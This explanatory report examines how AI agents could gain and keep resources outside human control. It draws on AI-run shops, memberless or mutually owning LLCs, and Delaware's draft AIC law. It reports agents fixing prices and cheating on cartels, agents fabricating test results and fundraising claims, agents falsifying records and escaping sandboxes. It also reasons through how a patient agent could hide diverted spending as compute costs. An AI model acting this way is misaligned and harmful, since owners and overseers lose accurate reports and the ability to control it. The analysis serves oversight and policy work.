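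In the August 2026 contest, the models could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same busy street. Unlike the GPT-4 agents that kept prices high without exchanging messages, these agents made an explicit agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon broke the agreement by undercutting it for its own benefit.

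All of this misconduct, like the price-fixing, served the goal Andon had set, which was to make money. It is evidence that agents will sometimes break rules to enrich the business they run, but it doesn't show whether an agent would also cheat that business for a goal of its own.

### HurumoAI and invented progress

A company run by agents can also fail because the agents invent their results, even if they do nothing wrong to outsiders. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in 2025 and staffed it with AI agents, as he described in *Wired* that November. The agent acting as chief technology officer phoned him to report user tests and a 40% improvement in mobile performance, neither of which had happened. The agent acting as chief executive claimed the company had raised a seven-figure sum from investors.

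These fabrications did lasting damage because the agents' notes recorded what they had said, so an agent could rely on a made-up test result the next day. The agents also had trouble stopping. After Ratliff joked that the team should go on an off-site trip, they exchanged more than 150 messages about it and used up the credit he had bought to run them. They eventually built a working prototype, but Ratliff and a Stanford student first had to limit their discussions.

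Fabrication of this kind would hinder a misaligned agent as much as an honest one, because an agent can't build up resources if it doesn't know whether its customers have paid. But owners who get used to false progress reports may stop treating them as a warning sign, and could mistake a report that hides a diverted payment for another routine fabrication.

### Handling money and spending it on a goal

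Suppose an agent runs a company with sales of $1 million a year and a net profit of 5%. Most of the $1 million goes to suppliers, landlords, couriers and the firm that provides the agent's AI model. The remaining $50,000 belongs to the company, and the owners can withdraw it. The agent can spend on its own goal only what it can divert without the owners noticing.

A misaligned agent running a company could in principle divert more than the profit by disguising its own spending as a business cost. Spending on computing would be the easiest to disguise, because an AI-run company has a legitimate reason to buy a lot of it. At Andon Market, where the bill for AI already exceeds revenue, a 10% increase in that bill would hardly stand out in the accounts. But Andon's founders say they monitor every interaction, so they might see why the agent made the purchase even if the amount looked ordinary.

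In April 2026, Anthropic let Claude agents trade employees' belongings for real money. The agents completed 186 deals worth about $4,000, and one agent bought 19 ping-pong balls with what the report on Pion's launch calls the agent's own money. Legally, the agent did not own that money, just as Luna does not own its budget. A legal form such as the AIC, proposed in a Delaware draft bill, would change who manages a company without making the agent its owner.

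### How long would $100,000 take to become $100 million?

If an agent ran a profitable company and reinvested all the profits, the compound growth rate would determine how fast it gained enough resources to matter beyond one firm. For example, at a hypothetical net growth rate of g a month, turning $100,000 into $100 million, a 1,000-fold increase, would take ln(1000) / ln(1 + g) months.

| Net growth per month | Equivalent growth per year | Months needed | Years needed |
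|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | about 142 | about 12 |
| 10% | 214% | about 72 | about 6 |
| 20% | 792% | about 38 | about 3 |

These are very high rates to sustain for years, and Andon Market has been losing money. A 5% return on its starting budget would be a profit of $5,000 a month, but it has lost an average of about $8,000 a month.

Most of the growth comes late. At 10% a month, the company would have only about $3 million after three years and would gain the last $50 million in little more than seven months. People would therefore have years to notice a problem while the company was small, but much less time once it was large.

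Any money the agent diverted would slow this growth. If the company could grow by 10% a month but the agent spent half of each month's gain on its goal, growth would fall to 5% and the company would need almost six more years to reach the same size. A patient agent would therefore do better to divert nothing at first, and until it started diverting money, its accounts would look the same as an honest manager's.

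The formula also holds only if the company can always reinvest its profits at the same rate of return. A vending machine's sales are limited by the number of people who walk past it. At the $63,000 a year that Andon considers a good result, earning $100 million in a year would take nearly 1,600 machines, each needing a site, stock and somebody to fill it. Software and online services face fewer physical limits on growth, so they are a more plausible route than shops.

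### Investors, competitors and falling margins

Outside investment would shorten the wait. A company that started with $10 million and grew 10% a month would reach $100 million in about 24 months instead of 72. An agent can ask for outside money, as Luna did when it applied for credit, but lenders and investors want somebody they can hold responsible. Andon's lease commits the company to $270,000 of rent over three years, far more than Luna's entire budget, so the landlord is relying on Andon and not on the agent.

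Investors would also ask for accounts, question the managers and often demand the power to replace them. Raising money would give an agent more resources, but it would also give more people a reason to examine how the agent used them. These checks can fail when investors are eager to buy into a fashionable business. An agent skilled at persuasion might exploit that eagerness, although investors would still have far more at stake than customers buying a can of cola.

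Competition is another obstacle because anyone can rent the same model. Pion is open to any owner Andon accepts from its waiting list. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* advertises a platform that creates a company from a single prompt and runs it without human intervention. Light Anchor, another start-up backed by Y Combinator, says its agents began with small jobs for online shops and now run several shops that Light Anchor owns. These are the companies' own claims and include no profit figures, but they suggest that others would soon copy a profitable agent.

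Imitators would push prices down towards costs. Suppose a company spends all its capital on stock each month and sells it for 20% more than its total costs. It grows by 20% a month and reaches $100 million in a little over three years. If rivals force the margin down to 5%, getting there takes almost twelve years, and at 1% it takes about 58. Customers would get much of the benefit, and so might the landlords and AI developers whose services every competitor needs.

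A misaligned agent would be at a disadvantage in such a market, because it would spend money on its own goal while its rivals could use theirs to cut prices. It could try to protect its margin by fixing prices with other agents. The Arena contests suggest that models will try this, but that a cartel may not last when each member profits from cheating. Andon scored each agent individually, so its contests did not test whether copies of one model with a shared goal would cheat less.

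An agent would escape much of this pressure if it had an advantage that rivals couldn't rent, such as an unreleased model or knowledge of a rival's plans gained through another position it holds. Without such an advantage, the ordinary economics of retailing would limit its growth even if nobody recognised it as misaligned.

### The evidence for conversion

The evidence that agents can earn resources is mixed. Andon says that by late 2025 frontier models were running its office vending machine at a profit, with people moving the stock and stepping in when the agents had problems. At the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café, agents had the wider discretion that a hybrid pathway needs, and both businesses lost money.

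No agent in these businesses is known to have directed money towards a lasting goal of its own. The experiments weren't designed to test for this, since Andon told its agents to make money and didn't train any of them to want something else. Vending-Bench measures how well an agent pursues an assigned goal, an ability that a misaligned agent would need but an honest one also has.

However, an agent can divert resources without making a profit. Luna's budget fell by $40,000 while Luna decided what to order, and an agent with a hidden goal could have diverted part of such a budget. It would be taking the owners' capital instead of the company's earnings, so it could continue only until the money ran out or the owners lost patience. A misaligned agent running a loss-making business could therefore take some money but would have little with which to expand.

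## Can software own property through a company with no members?

When an AI agent runs a business, the owners can withdraw the profits, replace the agent or close the business. American law calls the owners of a limited liability company (LLC) its members. Since 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that an LLC can continue after its last member leaves, with software making all its decisions. If he is right, a misaligned agent could keep its gains in a company with no owner to dismiss it.

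### Bayern's technique

Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, accepts that software is not a legal person but argues that agreements can direct the actions of companies, which are legal persons. An agreement can refer to almost anything that a court can verify, including the output of a computer program. Some firms already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates and nobody in the firm understands in detail, and the results are still legally binding. An operating agreement, the contract that sets an LLC's internal rules, could likewise commit the company to following whatever instructions a program outputs.

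*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes the technique in four steps. First, a person (the founder) forms an LLC in the ordinary way and becomes its only member. Second, the founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the LLC takes the actions that an autonomous system chooses. Third, the founder transfers to the LLC the machine the system runs on and any intellectual property rights in the software. Finally, the founder leaves the LLC under terms meant to keep it from dissolving.

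If the LLC then buys a warehouse, the LLC is the legal owner. The software can't own anything because the law still treats it as property, and it has itself belonged to the LLC since the third step. But the software controls the warehouse, because the LLC does what the software decides and has no members who could overrule it. The operating agreement also gives the software's decisions a legal force that an office agent's recommendations lack.

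The company must still obey the law. Regulators can fine it, creditors can sue it, and the state can seek to dissolve it. If nobody answers a lawsuit, the company loses by default, so the software must be able to hire a lawyer, or the founder must retain one in advance. Bayern suggests giving that lawyer the power only to defend lawsuits. The software doesn't need any particular kind of intelligence. One of Bayern's examples is a simple program that brokers cloud storage.

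A misaligned agent is not a legal person, so it would need an existing one to set up the first company. Once that company exists, it can form others and put other programs in charge of them. Bayern compares legal personhood to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on. The first company would therefore be the hardest for an agent to obtain.

### What happens when the last member leaves

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that legal experts wrote for states to adopt. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Taken alone, this rule would keep software from using a memberless LLC to own property for longer than that.

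Before leaving, however, the founder can write an operating agreement that extends the 90 days or removes the limit. The act lists the rules that an agreement may not change, and Bayern points out that the 90-day rule isn't on the list. An official comment on the 2013 version confirms that an agreement can change every ground for dissolution except dissolution by a court or by state administrators.

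New York's statute has a similar rule with a longer default. It lets a company continue without members for 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides (quoted in Bayern, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*). Virginia's statute sets no default time limit.

Several statutes allow an LLC to begin without members so that businesses can form "shelf" companies and keep them until a customer wants one. Bayern accepts that a dormant shelf company is different from one that software is actively running, but he argues that these laws show legislators have already considered companies without members and chosen to allow them.

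Even if the 90-day rule did apply, the company would continue to exist after dissolution during a period called winding up, when it could sell its assets and sue or defend itself. Winding up can take years, and people who aren't members can carry it out. Bayern thinks software could control the company during this period too, at least to close it down.

### Two companies that own each other

Bayern describes a variant for states that require LLCs to have members. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, whose operating agreements require them to follow the software's decisions. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder leaves both. Each company now has one member, the other, so the 90-day period never begins, even though no human owns either company.

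The software also decides what A does, so A won't use its position as B's member to change B's agreement and take control away from the software unless the software decides that it should. Traditional corporate law limits this kind of circular ownership by stopping a corporation from voting its own shares through a company it controls, because directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. According to Bayern, the typical LLC statute has no such rule. The two companies also don't need to vote, since their agreements already leave every decision to the software.

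LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, questions whether New York's statute or the uniform act allows an LLC to exist without members. He accepts, however, that two LLCs can own each other, and he thinks this arrangement is probably possible in nearly every American state.

A founder could also keep human members but leave them powerless. In one of Bayern's examples, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and the agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder then pays 20 of them to vote against everything. That leaves at most 980 votes in favor, so no change can pass. Courts can dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked, but they seldom do. A law requiring every company to have human members would not prevent this.

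### Would a court allow it?

Matthew Scherer, the main critic of the technique, argues that the statutes don't allow an LLC to last without members. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run the company.

Bayern replies that definitions aren't operative rules. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute expressly lets a company exist without members for 180 days. If the definition doesn't rule out those 180 days, it is hard to see how it could make them the maximum. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so every company, including one with no members, is one or the other.

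These replies are stronger as answers to Scherer's points about definitions than as predictions of what a judge would do. A judge could read New York's "such other period" as extra time to find a new member, and so refuse to enforce an agreement that set the period at a thousand years. The uniform act is more favourable to Bayern because, on his reading, it lets the agreement remove the limit completely.

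Scherer also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd, even if the text allows it. Bayern answers that companies with a single shareholder once seemed nearly as strange, and lawyers regarded them as the product of a loophole. He also asks how the question would reach a court. Suppose an LLC that a robot controls buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover the robot eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. Nobody has cheated them, so it is unclear what they could sue for. If a court dissolved the company, it would also have to decide whether the seller should get the house back and keep the $350,000.

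The example favours Bayern because nobody in it has suffered a loss. If the logistics firm's purchasing agent had diverted the firm's money to such a company, the firm would have an obvious claim, and a judge could order the company to repay the money without deciding whether an LLC may exist without members. The firm would find it harder to discover that the company was involved and to find its assets before the software moved them.

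Bayern's 2019 essay cites no court ruling for or against the technique, so he and Scherer disagree about what a court would decide. The technique might need only one state to accept it, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, and founders could choose that state. If New York's courts rejected the technique, their decision would protect New Yorkers only from companies formed in New York.

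Laws vary more outside the United States. India requires every company to have a board of human directors, though LoPucki thinks another Indian form, the limited liability partnership, would be easier for software to control. In an international survey he cites, 19 of 32 jurisdictions allowed one company to serve as a director of another, and eight prohibited it. German law can make shareholders pay for damage if they deliberately or very carelessly let someone who isn't allowed to be a director manage the company. That liability would discourage a founder who stayed but might not apply to one who had left.

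A ban on forming memberless companies would achieve little unless it also covered companies formed abroad. A company formed in one country can do business in most others while the law of its home country still governs its internal structure. In 2017 Bayern and several co-authors published versions of the technique for English, German and Swiss law. LoPucki reports that a Swiss company can move to foreign law without first liquidating.

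### Why LoPucki thinks identity matters more than ownership

LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA when he wrote the article, uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company controlled by software. He applies it only if the software makes the decisions without humans and the software's creator can no longer modify it. He thinks such companies would be very dangerous, mainly because they would give software an identity.

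He illustrates this with a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. The program can commit this crime without a company and can perhaps collect the ransom in bitcoin. But it can't lease an office, open a bank account, sue a supplier or order goods from Amazon, because the other party needs to know whom it is dealing with. The program could pretend to be a person, but that would be fraud, and somebody might discover that the person didn't exist or was someone else. Forming a company, by contrast, is legal, and businesses are used to dealing with companies through changing employees and lawyers.

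This argument fits the persistence and expansion links of the hybrid pathway. The logistics firm's agent acts in its employer's name and can no longer do so once the firm replaces it. A company the agent controlled would have a name, a credit history and contracts that didn't depend on the firm. LoPucki was writing before AI agents could interview job candidates by phone, as the shop manager Luna has done. A false human identity may now be easier to maintain than he expected, though a landlord or bank would still want to see documents.

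Bayern saw few disadvantages in letting software control companies, because it could already do nearly as much with the help of one willing human. LoPucki answers that removing the human matters in three ways. Software may pursue its goal more ruthlessly than even an unscrupulous person would. The threat of prison does not deter it, because there is nobody to imprison. It can also copy itself into many companies. A person who wants more companies must either recruit people to run them or run them all personally, and running them all personally makes it easier for a court to treat them as one.

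The point about ruthlessness depends on software having no sympathy for people unless somebody programs it in. That describes the software of 2018 better than language models, which often refuse harmful requests, at least when asked directly. The point about copying is stronger. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in each would, on average, survive in one of them. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of all ten adopting the ban would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one copy would survive about 65% of the time. If legislatures followed one another's example, the chance of survival would be lower, falling towards 10% if they always acted together.

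LoPucki also considers why anyone would create a company and give up control of it. The founder might want to finance terrorism, support a cause after death or simply see what happened. Some founders would want to avoid liability. If the software committed a crime that its founder had not specifically intended, prosecutors might be able to prove only that the founder had been reckless in launching it.

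### Four features of company law

LoPucki identifies four features of company law that would make algorithmic entities hard to stop. One is that software can lawfully control many kinds of company besides LLCs. Bayern had thought software could not control a corporation because corporations need a board of human directors. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation in Delaware, with a certificate stating that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware's Secretary of State accepted the filing, but that does not settle whether the certificate's terms would survive a challenge in court.

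Companies can also switch quickly and easily to being governed by another country's law. An algorithmic entity facing a ban in one country could merge with a company elsewhere, convert into a foreign company or sell its assets to a copy of itself, all without moving its physical operations. Of the eight jurisdictions LoPucki surveyed, only China and Japan placed meaningful limits on such changes.

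His third feature is secrecy. Governments, particularly in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller. Even a register of owners may list only another company, which is itself owned by a company in a third country.

The remaining feature is that governments compete for registration fees. Company fees and taxes supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A government that imposed strict disclosure rules would lose business to one that didn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act first. LoPucki concludes that this competition, combined with the ease of moving, makes it virtually impossible for any single government to regulate algorithmic control.

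His argument depends on software that can support itself, and in 2018 he thought AI researchers might already have solved that problem. His evidence included programs that had beaten people at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Eight years later, the AI-managed shop in San Francisco was still losing money. A company with no owners also has nobody to add money when it runs short, so most early algorithmic entities might go bankrupt. But one that started with diverted money and had few expenses could last a long time without making a profit.

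### Hidden controllers after August 2026

The usual remedy for secret ownership is to make each company name its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. LoPucki thought this was probably also the best way to detect algorithmic entities. An entity with no human controller would have to admit it or give a false name. Investigators of ordinary crime report that people who lend their names this way usually confess once police confront them.

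In 2018 the United States had no such requirement. A bill to create one had been before Congress for nine years, and LoPucki reported that it had little chance of passing. Congress later passed a disclosure law, the Corporate Transparency Act. From 1 January 2024, the act required many American and foreign companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an agency of the US Treasury (Weber and Issar, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*, 2026).

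In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting American companies from that requirement, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that the agency would also delete the information Americans had already submitted. The Treasury presented the change as relief for millions of small businesses and said it would not compromise national security. Foreign companies that must report still have to name the foreign individuals who own or control them.

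LoPucki's point about secrecy is therefore largely correct again for companies formed in the United States. A founder who used Bayern's technique in Ohio would not have to report to FinCEN, while one who formed the company abroad and registered it in the United States might have to. The exemption is "not necessarily" the end of the act for domestic companies, according to *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, a briefing by the law firm Butler Snow.

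A company normally needs an Employer Identification Number (EIN) to file taxes. To get one, it must still name a human "responsible party" who ultimately owns or controls the organisation, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025), which exempt only government bodies from naming a human. Two LLCs that own each other therefore can't name each other as the responsible party. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that a nominee, who acts for the company in name only, can never be the responsible party.

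The form records who controls the company at the time of application. In Bayern's technique, the founder could truthfully complete the form as the only member and then leave. The company would have to report the change within 60 days, but it would have no human controller to name. The IRS might not notice the change if the founder's name stayed on file. Under an IRS staff procedure, a foreign responsible party with no US taxpayer number can write "foreign" or "N/A" instead, which makes the name harder to check.

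The EIN rules may be more useful for slowing the copying that worries LoPucki. The IRS issues only one number per responsible party per day, so an agent would need more than three months to get numbers for 100 companies under one person's name. It could avoid the delay by finding more people, but each of them might ask questions or later talk to investigators.

### Blockchain companies and the Manfred claim

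Some legislators have encouraged software to take part in running companies. Vermont created a type of LLC that, in words Bayern quotes, "may provide for its governance, in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". A blockchain is a digital record that many computers maintain together, and programs stored on it can carry out rules automatically, for example by releasing a payment after a vote.

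Bayern cites the Vermont law as evidence that policy is moving in his direction. The law supports the second step of his technique, in which the operating agreement gives legal effect to a program's output. It supports the last step less strongly, because a company governed by software can still have human members, who might be able to change the program or divide up the assets.

In May 2026 a project called ClawBank claimed that its AI agent, Manfred, had formed its own LLC in Ohio. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog, reports that the agent applied for a tax number through the IRS's online portal and received one within seconds, then opened an insured bank account in the LLC's name and set up a wallet for more than 30 digital assets. It planned to begin trading cryptocurrency on its own by the end of the month. An account in Manfred's name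 posted on X, "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent," according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*.

The legal requirements make that declaration doubtful. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to sign the document that creates an LLC, and software is not a person. The LLC must also have a statutory agent, who receives its legal papers and must accept the appointment in writing. If Manfred filled in the forms, the law would most naturally treat it as a tool of whoever was using it. ClawBank's developer, Conder, built the project through a company in Kent, Ohio. He or that company would be an obvious candidate, but the published claims do not establish who signed.

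It is also unclear who the member is. The Ohio section doesn't require members' names, so the public filing may not identify them. If the tax application followed the instructions, it named a human being who owned or controlled the LLC, but the IRS keeps these applications confidential, so outsiders can't look up the name. Banks also make their own identity checks, and BlockEden.xyz reports that the bank received the customer information that federal law requires.

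The Manfred claim is weak evidence that software can own a company or operate without an owner. An LLC becomes memberless only when its last member leaves, and forming a company and opening accounts for it does not show that anyone has left. If ClawBank's account is accurate, the claim is better evidence that an agent can handle the paperwork.

### A human owner who stays

Other services let an AI agent run a company that a human still legally owns. A listing on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for AI agents, offers to form a Wyoming LLC in three to ten days for about $150. A human "sponsor" legally owns the business, supplies a Social Security number and is meant to oversee it, while the operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. ClawHub has flagged the listing for suspicious patterns, so its claims may be unreliable. The financial company Meow markets a similar process,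 and its *Form Your LLC in Claude* describes setting up a Delaware LLC and a bank account through a conversation with an AI model.

Relying on a human owner is a serious risk for a misaligned agent. Bayern describes an arrangement with a single remaining member as fragile, because by default that person can rewrite the agreement and take the company's money. An owner can also lose interest, die or confess to the police. But an owner gives the company a real person to name on the tax form and present to the bank, which a memberless company lacks. The company would also be an ordinary single-member LLC, so nobody would need to persuade a judge that its structure was legal.

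The owner wouldn't have to know that the agent was misaligned. Someone who believed they had bought a small automated business might sign what the agent prepared, accept a monthly payment and rarely look at the accounts. Bayern adds that a contract could restrict the owner's right to change the operating agreement, which would make the agent's position more secure. The agent would need only one person to accept such an offer, though many would probably refuse.

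## Would a legal form made for AI-run companies make them easier to control?

An AI agent that wanted its own company in 2026 would have to use a legal form designed for people, such as an LLC with an inattentive human owner. Some officials and scholars want to create one for AI-run companies, with an owner on record and money set aside to pay for harm. Werbach's reason for trying something similar, in *Agents, Inc*, is that when agents act with little human oversight, existing law may offer no way to identify who is responsible, trace the cause of the harm or ensure that someone can pay for it. Several states have instead passed laws that bar AI from being a legal person.

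### Delaware's draft bill

The most detailed proposal comes from Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC would be a legal person with a single owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

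At first, AICs would exist only in a 30-month trial programme. If the logistics firm were a Delaware company and wanted to move its purchasing into an AIC, it would apply to a state committee, describing the risks of the test and how it would wind the test down. It would have to prove that both it and the AIC had enough capital, and swear that it had "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide. Only two of its ten voting seats are reserved for people with experience in developing or using AI.

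If the committee approved, the firm would form the AIC and have 24 months to finish the test. The agent would have to document every action in a signed record, which officials could inspect. The Secretary of State, who runs the programme, could suspend the test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve. The firm could appeal to the committee but not to a court.

AICs in the trial could do business only with other organisations. The logistics firm could buy tyres through one, but Andon Market, the AI-managed shop in San Francisco, could not use the form to sell candles to passers-by. This limit protects consumers and would also keep an agent away from the customers who are easiest to mislead.

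The owner's promised power to terminate the agent is less reassuring, because the draft doesn't require anyone to test it. Shutting down the agent also wouldn't stop copies it had started elsewhere. The signed records are less reassuring too, because the agent being supervised writes them. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, asks how officials could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. The concern is practical, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records in July 2026.

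Under the draft, Delaware's public-records law also would not apply to records that companies submit to the programme. Officials could share the records with other agencies but would not have to publish anything until a final report. If one owner caught its agent diverting money, other firms using the same model might not hear about it in time to check their own agents.

Delaware's AI Commission still had questions in late October 2026 about the bill its subcommittee had drafted (Delaware Public Media, 2026, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Fasken expects the legislature to return to it in January 2027.

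Some descriptions from the autumn include safeguards that the June text lacks. Delaware Public Media reports that an attorney would review the agent's logs, and Fasken says the agent would need limits encoded in it before it started work. These safeguards may come from a later draft or from rules that officials intend to adopt.

### Could an AIC lose its human owner?

Bayern's technique, in which a founder leaves an LLC with no members and under software's control, would fail if the founder used it directly on an AIC. Under the June draft, an AIC dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change this. The draft also bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, so two AICs can't own each other.

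But the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC. During the trial, the member would have to be an organisation, because individuals can't apply. A founder could therefore apply through an LLC, get approval for the AIC and then leave the LLC. An organisation that dissolves stops being the AIC's member, so the AIC would survive only if the LLC could survive without members.

Delaware's LLC statute gives that plan weak support. A Delaware LLC with no members dissolves unless it gains a new member within 90 days or another period set by its operating agreement. The objection to New York's wording, that a longer period only gives the company more time to find a member, can also be raised here.

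Two LLCs that own each other would avoid the problem. Suppose LLC A is the AIC's member, LLC B is A's only member, and A is B's only member. Each LLC has a member, and the ban on AICs owning AICs doesn't apply because neither LLC is an AIC. The June draft's definition of a member doesn't exclude this arrangement.

The trial's other rules would make it hard to carry out. The applicant must name a human contact, and the AIC's registered agent, who receives its legal papers, must have the details of a human who represents the member. The committee would presumably refuse the application if it knew that the two companies had no human owner. The risk is greater after approval, because the draft doesn't expressly require an LLC that owns an AIC to report when its own owners change. The committee could add that duty by rule, or legislators could require every AIC to have an identified human at the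 top of its chain of ownership.

### Payouts and lawsuits

The draft lets either the member or the AI agent decide to distribute the AIC's money. Distributions can go only to the member, so this power is of little use to the agent if attentive people own the member. The agent might use regular payments to keep an inattentive owner content. But if the agent also controlled the LLC that owned the AIC, it could lawfully move money out of the supervised company and into one that no committee was watching. The draft's only financial limit is that the AIC must still have enough capital afterwards.

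An agent would have less power in court than press reports suggest. Under the June text, the company owns the assets, and only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name to enforce its rights. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* instead describes the agent as able to own assets and file lawsuits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction".

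That restriction matters because a company that can't sue has trouble collecting what customers owe it. If a large customer refused to pay, a misaligned agent would need its owner's cooperation to collect the money, which would give the owner a reason to look at the deal. An agent that controlled the owner would escape this check too.

### Who pays for the harm

If the logistics firm uses a purchasing agent directly, the law treats the agent as the firm's tool, and the firm may have to pay for damage the agent does. If the firm instead owns an AIC that uses the same agent, only the AIC is liable for its debts. The draft also protects the firm from claims that the AIC was merely its instrument or acted on its behalf, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time.

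Despite this protection, the owner is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, which includes conduct the owner should have known was illegal. The owner is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. An owner who never reads the agent's records might therefore still have to pay if a court decided that a reasonable owner would have noticed the problem.

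"Adequately capitalised" means, among other things, that the AIC's assets exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and that it holds at least that minimum in cash. The draft gives no figure. Suppose the minimum is $1 million and an AIC with assets of $1.5 million and no debts causes $5 million of damage. Under the liability rule, the owner would not have to pay for the damage. But the draft also requires the owner to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, that duty would require the owner to add more than $4.5 million, which would largely defeat the liability rule. The draft doesn't specify which provision prevails after an accident.

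If the protection does hold, it weakens the owner's reason to prevent rare disasters. For example, a model running an AIC worth $1 million might have a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the owner's expected loss is $10,000. A $50,000 safeguard that removed the danger would be well worth its cost to everyone else, but the owner would save money by not buying it. Frank Burns, a Delaware state representative, told Delaware Public Media that he thought the liability protection would encourage the use of riskier models.

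Ordinary companies create the same incentive, and societies accept it because limited liability helps people raise money for useful ventures. But human managers also risk their jobs, reputations and freedom when a company causes harm. Fasken lists the loss of these personal deterrents among the critics' main objections. An AIC's manager would not face them, and limited liability would still protect its owner, so the capital requirement would have to do more to deter harm.

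### The case for the AIC and its critics

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail and push the business offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They say a recognised legal form would give victims a specific company to sue and leave a trail for investigators. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs.

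Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. It also reports that Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to those revenues. At the draft's annual tax of $1,000, Delaware would need 20,000 AICs to raise $20 million, or 1% of that total, so a small trial would earn almost nothing. Delaware would earn much more only if AICs became permanent and popular, which gives the official who would supervise them a reason to want the trial to succeed. LoPucki expected competition for registration fees to create this kind of pressure.

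Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware had no overall plan to deal with the harm AI-run companies could cause. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea of a legal form for such companies "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourcing liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an "overly generous liability shield" that lacks a well-developed justification, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

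In October, James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House's main investigative committee, asked Delaware for its documents on the plan. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he feared the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. He also said hidden interests might use the rules to keep out competitors. Governor Matt Meyer dismissed the timing of the letter, which arrived shortly before an election.

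Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to avoid liability, and says the state is trying to define where it falls. The June text does define this, but it often places liability on a company with limited funds. A victim who couldn't otherwise identify anyone to sue would be better off, though someone who could have sued a large firm for the actions of its own agent might be worse off.

After the summer's incidents, critics asked why Delaware would trust a "sandbox" when agents had escaped from several. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, replied that those were technical sandboxes, meant to contain software, while Delaware's is a set of legal rules. He compared the technical kind to a firewall and the legal kind to a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall.

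The distinction is sound, but Delaware's rules depend on the technical controls. An order to suspend an AIC has no effect on its agent unless the owner can stop the agent. OpenAI's long-running model got past a barrier during internal use, even though OpenAI has far more expertise in containing agents than most firms that might own an AIC.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* proposes a broader version of the same idea, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own an A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The proposal is meant to solve the problem of identifying AI agents. In the article's opening example, seventeen copies of one model work with systems from other developers to improve a home internet connection, and together they gain unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. When investigators arrive,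 some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or whom it was working for.

An A-corp could act only by presenting a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions, such as authority to order tyres worth up to €5,000. A contract made without the certificate would not bind the company. Investigators could trace any binding contract to the A-corp and then to its owners, whose names would be public. A change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land.

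The A-corp rules are stricter about ownership than the Delaware draft. An AIC's public filing names its member, but in the trial that member must be an organisation, so the filing might reveal little about the people behind it. An A-corp must have identifiable human owners, so two LLCs that owned each other could not qualify.

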